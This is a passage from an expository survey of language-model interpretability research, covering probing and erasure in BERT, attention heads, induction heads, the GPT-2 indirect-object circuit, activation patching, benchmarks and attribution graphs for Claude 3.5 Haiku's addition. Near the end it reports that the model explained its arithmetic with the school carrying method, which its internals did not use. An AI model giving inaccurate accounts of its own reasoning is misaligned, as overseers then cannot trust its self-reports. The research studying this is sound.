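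Removing any directions from a vector can do damage, whatever information they held, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of directions at random. The table gives some of their results for the smaller BERT when the word to predict was visible in the input. Before any removal, BERT predicted 94 percent of words correctly.

| Property | Accuracy of an ordinary probe | Word prediction after removing the property | Word prediction after random removal |
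|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed part of speech (45 tags) | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech (12 tags) | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

Broad part of speech is the clearest example of a property that BERT uses. Erasing it lowered accuracy by 32 points, compared with 4 for random removal, and accuracy recovered fully when Elazar and colleagues supplied the correct tags again and retrained the last step. A probe could find the starts of phrases 85 percent of the time, against 59 percent for guessing, but erasing this information did no harm. Across the six properties in the study, the ordinary probe's accuracy did not correlate significantly with the damage from erasure.

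Elazar and colleagues also listed grammatical links between words among the properties that matter, but the evidence for these is much weaker. Erasing them meant removing 738 of the 768 directions in the vectors, and removing that many at random was enough to cut word-prediction accuracy to 12 percent. In a second experiment, where the word was hidden as in BERT's training, random removal did exactly as much harm as targeted removal.

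In the experiment with hidden words, removing information about parts of speech cut BERT's accuracy on words such as "the" and "a" from 82 to 17 percent, but on nouns only from 43 to 34 percent. In some sentences, BERT guessed "rotate" instead of "and", and "say" instead of "of". It seems to use the information mostly to predict small grammatical words.

In these experiments, erasing broad part of speech did the most damage in layer 11 of 12 when the word was visible, although the pipeline claim puts parts of speech early. An ordinary probe could not have found this, because it read the tags with more than 80 percent accuracy at every layer. When the word was hidden, layer 3 and its neighbours mattered most, along with layer 12. The results are not strictly comparable with those of Tenney's team, which drew its main conclusions from the larger BERT, while Elazar and colleagues used the smaller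 one. Still, the layer where a property is easiest to read is evidently a poor guide to the layer where the model depends on it.

Erasure is imprecise. It removes only what a linear probe can detect, later layers sometimes recover the property, and anything correlated with the property is removed too. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) reports that the procedure also makes random changes to the vectors, and shows that two newer methods remove information more precisely. The random control in the 2020 study offers some protection against this problem, and a loss of 32 points compared with 4 is hard to attribute to noise. Smaller effects, such as the one for names, are less certain.

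### What attention weights can explain

While some BERTologists trained probes, others looked at attention, which seems to need no decoding. A plot of the attention weights, the share each token gets in a head's mix, appears to show what the model is doing.

Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, examined all 144 heads of the smaller BERT. They treated each head as a ready-made classifier that, given a word, picks the other word receiving the most attention. One head in layer 8 linked direct objects to their verbs with 86.8 percent accuracy, compared with 40 percent for the best simple rule, which always picks the word a fixed number of places away. Another linked words like "the" to their nouns with 94.3 percent accuracy, compared with 51.7 percent for the rule. A head in layer 5 found an earlier mention of the same person or thing in 65 percent of cases,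 close to the 69 percent achieved by a system with hand-written rules.

Some heads that appear to track grammar do little better than a rule that always picks the word a fixed distance away. For compounds of two nouns, the best head scored 70.4 percent and the rule scored 70.2. No head handled grammar in general. The best one found the right parent for 34.5 percent of words, compared with 26.3 percent for always choosing the next word. Clark and colleagues also trained a probe on the attention weights of all the heads, along with ordinary word embeddings, and it reached 77 percent. They concluded that BERT's attention captures a good deal of English grammar but spreads it over many heads.

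The largest attention weights were the least informative. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of all attention goes to a marker that only separates stretches of text. In the head for direct objects, words that are not nouns mostly attend to this marker. Clark and colleagues proposed that attending to it is a way of doing nothing when a head's speciality doesn't apply, and they found that small changes in attention to the marker barely affect BERT's predictions. Using attention to measure importance would therefore have wrongly ranked the marker above every word in the sentence.

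Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace had raised this problem a few months earlier in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019). Their models were mostly recurrent networks with a single layer of attention, trained for tasks such as classifying texts. If attention explains a prediction, they reasoned, it should agree with other measures of which words matter, and different attention should lead to a different prediction. They found that attention agreed little with the effect of deleting each word in turn. They then shuffled the attention weights. They also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that left the output nearly unchanged, and these were often easy to find. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) retells one of their examples, in which a model reads that John and Sandra each travelled to the garden and has to say where John is. Moving the attention to an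 irrelevant word barely changed the answer.

Sarah Wiegreffe, later one of the historians of the word "mechanistic", and Yuval Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019). They objected, among other things, that Jain and Wallace had computed the alternative attention weights separately for each text. A real model produces its attention for every text from one set of trained parameters, so the attention for one text can't be chosen independently of the rest. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole models to behave like the originals but with different attention patterns, and found that these patterns helped a simpler classifier less than the original ones did. They concluded that whether attention explains a prediction depends on the task and on what the explanation is for. Attention fails if an explanation has to be the only possible account of a prediction, but one plausible account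 among several may be enough for some purposes.

The exchange means that Clark's heads are good evidence of where grammatical patterns occur in BERT, but weak evidence of what those patterns do. Researchers can also easily find a striking picture among 144 heads, and Rogers and colleagues warned that papers often illustrate attention with hand-picked examples that prove little. To show that BERT relies on the head for direct objects, researchers would need to disable that head and see which predictions change.

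### The pipeline claim re-examined

By 2022 the pipeline had become a standard description of BERT. Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, checked the published numbers and found that researchers had judged the order largely by eye. They calculated the correlation between each task's place in the pipeline and its centre of gravity, using all eight of the tasks Tenney's team had used. It was 0.319, where 1 would be a perfect match, and a correlation of this size can easily arise by chance with eight tasks. For the expected layer the correlation was 0.933, which looks like strong support for the pipeline.

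Niu and colleagues argue that the second figure, the expected layer, is misleading because it multiplies gains by layer numbers, so a small gain in layer 20 counts as much as a gain ten times larger in layer 2. The largest gain came in one of the first four layers for every task, and in the first layer for six of the eight. The tasks concerned with meaning differ mainly in having gains spread over more layers, which raises the average. The same data would fit a model in which every kind of information runs through all the layers in parallel, with meaning distributed more evenly than grammar. Niu and colleagues call the evidence for the pipeline "at best, inconclusive".

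They reached a similar verdict on another 2019 study, in which Ganesh Jawahar and co-authors had placed surface features such as sentence length in BERT's lower layers, grammar in the middle layers and meaning in the upper layers. Surface features did come first, but grammar and meaning were hard to separate by layer. The score for verb tense, which counted as meaning, differed by only 0.3 points between layers 6 and 11.

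Niu and colleagues then built a probe that could select among words as well as layers, and trained it from 20 different random starting points. The layer it selected varied with the sentence and the starting point, but the word was far more stable. To work out a sentence's tense, the probe used the verb, or a fragment such as "-ed", at almost every layer. To judge the depth of a sentence's tree, it used prepositions at layer 3.2 on average and nouns at layer 7.3, although a pipeline would process both parts of speech in the same step.

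Later models have given the layered picture some support. In *Echoes of BERT* (2025), Li and Subramani probed 25 models, from BERT to members of the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, on eight linguistic tasks in English and found that the broad order persists. In *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2026), they looked at two properties in six languages. A word's identity was easy to read in early layers and became harder to read with depth, but a linear probe could read inflection, such as whether a noun is plural, throughout the model. That properties become harder to read at different rates is a weaker claim than that the model processes language in a sequence of steps. The depth at which linguistic knowledge appears also varies by model, as an earlier study of BERT's relatives, *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place* (2021), found.

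The best recent evidence for the pipeline comes from an intervention. *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* (2026) identifies a pattern, called magnets, in the vectors of BERT, Gemma, Qwen and Llama, and reports that it changes from layer to layer along linguistic lines. In BERT, magnets in the early layers influenced a grammatical task more than a task about meaning, and magnets in the late layers influenced the meaning task more. The 2019 studies lacked this kind of causal evidence. However, the intervention was tested on only one task of each type, in English, and nobody has yet repeated it in the newer models, where the method is harder to apply.

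### How human-like is BERT's grammar?

Even if BERT did work as a pipeline, that would not make it much like a person. Niu and colleagues note that strict stages became popular only in the late 1970s and early 1980s, when some psychologists also thought that people process sentences in separate modules. Other psychologists soon described human processing as incremental and highly flexible, and saw the stages as a convenient simplification. On that view, the change in the probe's label for "toronto" is closer to human reading than the orderly pipeline in the paper's title.

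BERT's vectors do resemble linguists' descriptions of grammar. A suitable method can find parts of speech, parse trees and direct objects in them, even though the model learned from plain text. *A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT* (2026) studies four basic clause patterns, of the sort that distinguishes "She gave him a book" from "She read a book". It finds that they form separate clusters in layers 3 to 7 and presents this as support for the linguistic theory that such patterns are units of grammar in their own right. But it also reports that a probe can identify the pattern from every main word of the clause after layer 2, while attention distinguishes the patterns mainly by the link between verb and object. Much of the information the probe can read may therefore have no effect on what the model does next.

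If models used these structures as linguists suppose, those whose grammar is easier to read from their vectors should do better on tests of grammar. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) tested this and found that probing for syntax does not explain how models perform on such tests. BERT also makes mistakes that one would not expect from its parse trees, such as mishandling negation. Linguists who find noun phrases in a sentence assume that a speaker needs them to build it, but BERT's last step predicts words just as well when the information about where phrases begin is erased from its vectors.

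## Tracing a circuit that completes a sentence

By erasing information about parts of speech, Elazar and colleagues showed that BERT's predictions depend on it, but erasure doesn't reveal how the network uses that information. Mechanistic interpretability in the strict sense has to explain this. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, identify two assumptions behind such work: that an algorithm simpler than the whole network can explain a given behaviour, and that a small part of the network carries out that algorithm. People must be able to read the algorithm, but it need not be one they use. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, note that a model's concepts may be unrelated to those of a person doing the same task.

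### How two heads continue a pattern

One of the simplest mechanisms that researchers understand well is the induction head, which Elhage and colleagues discovered in their two-layer toy models. If B followed A earlier in a text and A appears again, an induction head makes B more likely. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, illustrate this with the opening of a Harry Potter book, where "Dursley" follows "Mrs". If each word is one token, the mechanism has three steps:

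1. At the position of "Dursley", a head in an early layer attends to the token just before it and adds a record of that token, "Mrs", to the residual stream.
2. When "Mrs" appears again, the induction head, which sits in a later layer, computes a query that matches any position whose record contains "Mrs". The key at "Dursley" includes that record, so this position gets most of the head's attention.
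3. The induction head copies "Dursley" from there and raises its score as the next token.

The same steps work for any A and B, so a model can continue a repeated sequence of random tokens that never occurred in its training. They can also make its predictions worse. When "Mrs Potter" appears for the first time, after two mentions of "Mrs Dursley", a model with induction heads predicts "Potter" less accurately than it did before the heads formed.

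Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning, the ability to use earlier text to predict later text. They measured this ability by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. The ability rose abruptly in models with more than one layer, after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. Before the rise, models typically gave the correct token less than 1.2 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50, and afterwards about 1.5 times as much. Induction heads formed in the same period. Neither change happened in one-layer models, where no head can use another head's output.

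To test whether induction heads cause in-context learning or merely appear at the same time, Olsson and colleagues also intervened in small models. They changed the design so that the key at each position could include information about the preceding token, which makes the first of the two heads unnecessary. With this change, one-layer models also acquired in-context learning. The researchers then removed heads from trained models and found that almost all the in-context learning in small models without feedforward networks came from induction heads. Removing induction heads also impaired in-context learning in small models with feedforward networks, but the researchers considered this only suggestive evidence that the heads were the main cause, since heads and feedforward networks may produce the ability together.

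Olsson and colleagues removed no heads from their full-scale models, which had up to 13 billion weights. Their evidence for these models is the timing, which they could check at only about 15 points in training, and some striking examples. One induction head in the largest model also attended to the matching words when a sentence reappeared in another language. They acknowledge another possible explanation for the timing. The abrupt change may be when layers learn to work together in general, which would produce induction heads and other useful mechanisms at once.

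Later experiments have extended the causal evidence to somewhat larger models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing all induction heads reduced the prediction of artificial sequences to chance in models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, and severely damaged it in a model with 3 billion. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect. But *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that when a model has to pick up a task from a few examples, some of the most influential heads are not induction heads. Induction heads clearly contribute to in-context learning, but it remains uncertain whether they account for most of it in large models.

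### From "John" to "Mary"

The sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" should end with "Mary", the indirect object of "gave". Copying an earlier pattern would not produce that answer. After the second "John", an induction head would promote "and", the word that followed the name the first time. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, arrives at "Mary" in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They generated sentences of this kind from 15 templates, and the model ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3 percent of the time.

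The researchers' explanation is that the model finds the names in the sentence, discards any name that occurs twice, and outputs the one that is left. A circuit of 26 attention heads, in seven groups, carries out this algorithm.

From the second "John", three duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and signal that the name has already occurred. Four induction heads, also at the second "John", produce the same signal indirectly by attending to "and", where two previous token heads have recorded that the preceding word was "John". Later heads use the induction heads' output as a pointer to the first "John", a use nobody had expected from the earlier research.

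The remaining heads work at the final "to", where the model predicts the next word. Four S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) attend to the second "John", pick up the signal and change the queries of three name mover heads. A name mover head copies whichever name it attends to, and the changed query steers it away from "John". The name movers put an average of 59 percent of their attention on the correct name, here "Mary", and raise its score.

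Two negative name mover heads instead lower the score of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this prevents the model from being too confident, since training penalises confident mistakes heavily. The other eight are backup name mover heads, most of which have little effect on the output until someone removes the name movers.

### Activation patching

Wang and colleagues found these heads with variants of activation patching. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the basic procedure, which takes three runs of the model:

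1. In the clean run, the model processes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the researchers store its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, it processes "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", which should end with "John".
3. In the patched run, it processes the corrupted sentence again, but the researchers replace the output of one head with the output they stored from the clean run.

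If the patched run shifts the prediction back towards "Mary", the head carries information that affects the choice of name. To measure the shift, researchers use logits, the scores that a model computes for each token before converting them into probabilities. The logit difference (LD) is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". In GPT-2 small it averages 3.56 on uncorrupted sentences, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The normalised effect of a patch is

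effect = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

A patch that changes nothing has an effect of 0, and one that fully restores the original preference has an effect of 1. In a made-up example, the logit difference is 3 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and −1.5 in the patched run. The effect is (−1.5 + 3) / (3 + 3) = 0.25, so this head restores a quarter of the preference for "Mary".

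Patching a head can change everything computed after it, so the result does not show which later heads use its output. Wang and colleagues therefore developed path patching, which changes only what a chosen later component receives from the head and holds the other attention heads at their original values. They also patched in the opposite direction, inserting activations from a sentence with three unrelated names into the run on the original sentence. Patching an important path this way lowers the logit difference.

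They worked backwards from the output, using path patching to find first the name movers, then the S-inhibition heads that affect the name movers' queries, and then the heads that detect the repetition. They also checked what the heads do. In one check, they simulated a name mover head that attends entirely to one name, and that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head.

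In a further experiment, they asked what the S-inhibition heads pass on about "John". The signal could contain the name itself or the position where it first occurred. By patching in outputs from sentences with different names, different positions or both, they found that

LD ≈ 2.31 *p* + 0.99 *n*

where *p* is 1 if the position information is correct and −1 if it points to the other name, and *n* is 1 for the correct name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the other name in the sentence. With the right name but the wrong position, the model preferred "John". The circuit therefore relies more on where the repeated name stood than on what it was.

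The way researchers corrupt a sentence affects which heads they find. Zhang and Nanda patched single heads in GPT-2 small and compared swapping a name with adding random noise to its embedding. When they measured the probability of the correct answer, swapping identified three of the four S-inhibition heads but neither of the two main duplicate token heads. Noise identified two S-inhibition heads and one of the main duplicate token heads. With either method, they missed at least two of the three name movers. They recommend swapping because noise produces inputs unlike those the model normally processes.

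### Testing the circuit

Wang and colleagues tested their explanation in three ways. One test measured faithfulness, or how closely the circuit on its own behaves like the whole model. To isolate the circuit, they replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output over sentences containing three unrelated names. These averages keep what the sentences have in common, such as that a name should come next, but remove which name it is. The logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit kept 87 percent of the model's preference for the right name.

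The researchers discovered the backup heads when they removed all three name movers from the model. The logit difference fell by only 5 percent, far less than expected, because other heads took over the copying. Wang and colleagues suspect that the cause is dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages spare capacity. A head can matter a great deal in normal operation even if the model does almost as well without it. A circuit can also be faithful and still leave out a second route that the model uses.

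They devised the completeness test to catch such omissions. If a circuit includes everything the model uses, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model should have the same effect. For any set of heads *K* in the circuit, the difference

|LD(circuit without *K*) − LD(model without *K*)|

should therefore be small. It was small when they removed random sets of heads or one whole group. But when they searched for the sets that would make it as large as possible, they found differences of up to 3.09, almost as large as the model's entire logit difference. The circuit is therefore incomplete in some way that its discoverers could not explain.

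Minimality requires that the circuit contain no unnecessary heads. Because backup heads can hide another head's contribution, Wang and colleagues tested each head after removing others that might do the same job. Every head then had an effect, though for some it was only about 1 percent of the original logit difference. They also built a simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads. It was about as faithful as the full circuit but much less complete, so a good faithfulness score alone doesn't establish that a circuit is complete.

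If the model discards repeated names, as this explanation holds, then repeating both names should cause mistakes. When Wang and colleagues inserted "Mary had a good day" between the trip to the store and the sentence in which John gives away a bottle of milk, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability 23 percent of the time, compared with 0.7 percent for the original sentences. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was only 0.4 percent. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit, and that they don't fully understand what happens inside the model when it processes them. Still, the mistake suggests a procedure quite unlike ordinary reading, since the sentence about Mary would hardly lead a person to choose the wrong name.

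### Scores that depend on the method

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) measured the same circuit in several other reasonable ways in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, and their results make the 87 percent look less solid. Some measurements gave scores above 100 percent, meaning that the circuit preferred the right name more strongly than the whole model did, and others gave scores below zero. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit in terms of connections between heads, but when Miller and colleagues removed connections instead of whole heads, the typical score was well over 100 percent. The circuit matches the model on average, but scores varied greatly between sentences, and on many of them it does not match the model.

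Miller and colleagues argue that the method of removal partly defines the task. Setting a head's output to zero also destroys information that is the same in every sentence, so a circuit that passes this test must include whatever makes the model output a name at all. Replacing the output with an average preserves that information, so the circuit only has to choose between the names. Neither method is wrong, but they require different circuits.

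They demonstrated this on tiny transformers compiled from known programs, so there was no doubt about the correct circuit. In one, a connection carries only information about word positions, which never varies. The connection belongs to the circuit if researchers remove components by setting them to zero, but not if they substitute values from another input. Three automatic methods for finding circuits had seemed to fail on these models. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of removal to define the correct circuit and to search for it, all three found it perfectly. The problem is therefore manageable if researchers state exactly what they removed and how. No two of the seven earlier studies that Miller and colleagues compared had used the same procedure.

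### Several explanations for one network

A more basic objection is that a circuit that passes every test may be only one of many that would. Méloux and colleagues examined networks so small that they could check every possible circuit. They trained one, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network could do this by checking that at least one input is true and that they are not both true, or by separately detecting "the first without the second" and "the second without the first".

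The researchers found 85 circuits within this network that computed XOR perfectly. Each could be read as a sequence of logical steps in about 536 ways on average. They also tried starting from an algorithm and looking for neurons that, when intervened on, behaved like its intermediate steps. They tested two algorithms this way and found 159 perfect matches in total, with some for each. Keeping only the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate. The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 in networks with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 in networks with five. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, but not to one.

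Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic reply that an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control the network. By that standard, the circuit for "John" and "Mary" did fairly well, since researchers used it to construct sentences that make the model err. But accepting this reply means giving up some of the original ambition, because researchers cannot say which algorithm the network uses if two incompatible ones fit equally well. Another reply is that toy networks differ drastically from language models. Méloux and colleagues agree, but think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should explain why.

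*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) examines the same question in pre-trained language models from three families. It takes small groups of neurons that appear to cause an answer and tests every subset of each group. Uncertain answers often have alternative explanations, and confident answers have them less often. This result is milder than the one for toy networks. But the study also confirms the problem with removal methods, because setting neurons to zero led to completely different conclusions about the same neurons than substituting values from another input.

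### One task in one small model

Even a unique and complete circuit for this task would explain very little of GPT-2 small, which is tiny by current standards. Wang and colleagues did not study the feedforward networks, although the model fails the task without the ones after the first layer. Their circuit also explains only why the model gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John". The correct name has an average probability of 49 percent, and the circuit does not explain the probabilities of words other than the two names. A first look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, again found a few heads with a strong direct effect on the output, but some of them did not attend to either name.

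Wang and colleagues compare their work to biologists' use of model organisms, in which studying one species closely reveals things that hold for others. Backup heads and negative heads are plausible candidates for findings that generalize in this way. The comparison works only if researchers also study other models and tasks, but for several years many of them returned to the same sentences in the same model.

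### A common set of tests

Mueller and colleagues built their benchmark, MIB, partly to change this. It keeps the sentences about indirect objects and adds arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question, one of them on school science. The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1, with 8 billion weights. Everyone who enters a method uses the same corrupted inputs, and the final test includes names that did not appear in the public data. MIB defines faithfulness as

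faithfulness = (LD_circuit − LD_empty) / (LD_model − LD_empty)

where "empty" means the model with every component patched. A score of 1 means that the circuit matches the model. Since a larger circuit can more easily be faithful, the benchmark scores each method on circuits of many sizes, from 0.1 percent of the model's connections upwards. One of its two summary measures rewards circuits that perform the task well. The other is the average distance between faithfulness and 1, so it also counts parts of the model that hinder the right answer, such as negative name movers.

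The BlackboxNLP workshop used MIB for an open competition in 2025. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that four teams entered ten methods. The table combines some of their results with those of Mueller and colleagues. It shows the average distance from perfect faithfulness on the indirect-object task, so lower scores are better.

| How the method chooses connections | GPT-2 small | Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion weights) |
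|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Patching each connection in turn | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| A fast approximation to patching (EAP-IG-inputs) | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Scoring whole paths from input to output | 0.02 | 0.57 |
| Discarding connections whose effect is inconsistent | 0.02 | 0.01 |

All four serious methods do almost equally well on GPT-2 small, the model on which researchers had developed many of their techniques, but two of them do far worse on Qwen2.5. Mueller and colleagues suggest that patching each connection did poorly because it is so slow that they had to use fewer examples, and because it tests connections one at a time when several may act together.

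The benchmark standardises the scoring but leaves open whether researchers should look for heads, single neurons, or directions in the activations. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) propose treating all of these as mediators, a term from statistics for the intermediate steps through which a cause has its effect. Studies of different components could then use the same theory and comparable tests. Mueller and colleagues found that most of the studies they surveyed still relied on ad hoc evaluations.

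## How a model adds two numbers

The circuit for "John" and "Mary" copies a name that is already in the text. The answer to "36+59=" is not in the text, so the model has to compute it. Much of this computation happens in the feedforward networks, which Wang and colleagues did not study. Each neuron in a feedforward network computes a single number, its activation, from the residual stream at one position. It then multiplies a fixed list of numbers by that activation and adds the result to the residual stream.

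### Why single neurons are hard to read

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they seem to respond to several unrelated things, so researchers can't follow a calculation just by labeling the neurons and tracing it from one to the next. The best-known example is a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs.

The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. The Astral Codex Ten post *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* shows how two neurons could represent five concepts. An activation of 0.5 in neuron A and 0 in neuron B might mean "dog", while 1 in A and 0.5 in B might mean "apple". Neuron A is active for both, so it seems to have no consistent meaning. The drawback is interference. If a text mentions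 a dog and a heart, the two patterns add up, and the total may look like "apple". Superposition is therefore practical only if few features are active at once, which is plausible for language because any one sentence uses very little of what a model has learned.

*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a neuron can also be polysemantic without superposition. Suppose a network has two neurons and only two features. If "dog" makes both neurons positive, and "apple" makes the first positive and the second negative, then the first neuron responds to both concepts. But the network has as many neurons as features, and the two patterns don't interfere, so there is no superposition.

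### Splitting activations into features

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to undo superposition. Given a list of activations *x* from the model, it computes a strength *f*ᵢ, which is zero or positive, for each of a large number of features. It also has a direction *d*ᵢ for each feature, a list of numbers as long as *x*. It uses these to rebuild the activations:

*x̂* = Σᵢ *f*ᵢ *d*ᵢ

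In the simplest version, training minimises

loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σᵢ *f*ᵢ

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activations. The second penalises the autoencoder for using features, so it learns to describe each input with few of them. Researchers choose λ, and a larger value gives fewer active features but less accurate rebuilt activations.

Suppose two neurons have activations of (0.6, 0.8), and the autoencoder has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could rebuild the activations perfectly from the first two features, with strengths of 0.6 and 0.8 and a penalty of 1.4λ. It could also do so from the third feature alone, with a strength of 1 and a penalty of λ. Training favours using the third feature, which is spread over both neurons, because the penalty is lower.

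Anthropic researchers applied this method in 2023 to a model with one layer and 512 neurons. They split its activations into more than 4,000 features, including some for DNA sequences, Hebrew text and legal language.

To trace a calculation, researchers also need to know how one feature affects the next. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore used a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. A transcoder reads the input of a feedforward network and predicts its output, rather than rebuilding the activations it receives as an autoencoder does. Its loss has the same two parts, an error and a penalty for using features. In their version, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of the feedforward networks in that layer and all later ones. They trained transcoders with up to 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku,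 a small commercial model Anthropic released in 2024.

Researchers can replace the feedforward networks with the transcoder and study the resulting replacement model as an imperfect stand-in for the original. For an 18-layer test model, the best replacement had the same most likely next token as the original on 50 percent of the test prompts. The test was fairly hard because Ameisen and colleagues had left out prompts on which the original was wrong or more than 80 percent confident.

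### Building an attribution graph

For any single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues can close this gap. They measure the difference between the transcoder's output and the real feedforward network's output, and add it back as an "error node". They also hold the attention patterns fixed at the original model's values. The model with the transcoder then produces exactly the same output as the original, though it may still compute that output differently.

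An attribution graph shows how the features active on that prompt influence one another and the output. The influence of an earlier feature *s* on a later feature *t* is

*A*(*s* → *t*) = *a*ₛ *w*(*s* → *t*)

where *a*ₛ is the activation of *s* and *w* is the strength of the connection between them. If *s* has an activation of 2 and the connection is 0.5, it contributes 1 to the input of *t*. The total of all such contributions, including those from error nodes, determines whether *t* becomes active. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. The software removes the least important parts, which typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth and the share of behaviour explained by 20 percent. The researchers then group features with similar meanings by hand.

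Such a graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. To test it, researchers change features in the original model and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model completed it with "Austin". The graph contained a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The graph also contained direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so the two-step path operated alongside a shortcut.

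### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues first ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 to learn what the features active in addition problems stand for. They plotted each feature's activation on a grid, with the first number on one axis and the second on the other. A feature that responds to sums of about 92 would appear as a diagonal band, and one that responds to second numbers ending in 9 would appear as ten evenly spaced lines.

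For 36 + 59, the graph contains two main paths, which run in parallel:

- The approximate path estimates the size of the answer. A feature for adding something near 57 feeds into one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which in turn feeds into one for sums near 92.
- The exact path finds the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 feed into a feature for adding such a pair, which feeds into one for sums ending in 5.

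The labels are the researchers' approximate descriptions of what they saw in the plots. The paths meet in the output, where both support 95. It ends in 5 and is 3 away from the estimate of 92, while the next closest number ending in 5, 85, is 7 away.

The usual school method starts with 6 + 9 = 15, writes down the 5 and carries the 1, then computes 3 + 5 + 1 = 9. Without the carried 1, the answer would be 85. The model's approximate path can distinguish 95 from 85 without a separate step for carrying. If this account is right, an estimate that is too far off should sometimes produce an answer that has the correct last digit but is wrong by exactly 10.

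Lindsey and colleagues compare the middle step of the exact path to a lookup table and note that many people have also memorised the sums of one-digit numbers. Unlike familiar human methods, the model combines a memorised digit with an estimate made at the same time.

They then asked the model for 36 + 59 in a chat, and afterwards asked how it had got the answer. It described the school method, including the carried 1. The graph for the chat version contained the same kinds of features as before, so the model had not switched to that method. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training. A model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but it learns to add through whatever changes to its weights make its answers more accurate, so the two need not agree. The model's explanation therefore can't be taken as evidence of how it adds, though one false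 explanation doesn't establish that models can never report their own states.

The lookup feature for 6 and 9 was also active in texts without a plus sign. In a table of astronomical measurements, it was active where an observation had begun at minute 6 and earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the next number was likely to be 45. It was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume, gives 1995, the year of the cited article. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the model changed its prediction to 1998.

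This is the best evidence that the feature does arithmetic, since a model that had only memorised "36+59=95" would not be expected to use the same feature to work out a journal's date. Researchers still do not know how the model recognises that such a text calls for addition, or how it works out which numbers to add.

### Heuristics and helices

Two other studies, both of models with public weights, describe addition differently. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin and co-authors examined individual neurons in Llama 3, Pythia and GPT-J and concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics". Each important neuron responds to a simple pattern, such as a first number within a certain range or a result with a certain last digit, and raises the scores of answers that fit. For example, one neuron gives the largest boost to "5", "005" and "05", and they classified it partly as a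 detector of results between 4 and 6. The correct number gets the highest score because more of the active neurons boost it than any other number, so no single neuron has to identify the answer. Switching off neurons whose heuristics applied to a problem reduced accuracy more than switching off the same number of other important neurons.

Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), studied the activations that represent numbers in GPT-J, Pythia and Llama 3.1. They found that these lie on a generalised helix. As numbers increase, their representations move steadily in one direction while also going round several circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 or 100 numbers. On a circle with period *T*, the number *a* has the angle

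angle(*a*) = 360° × *a* / *T*

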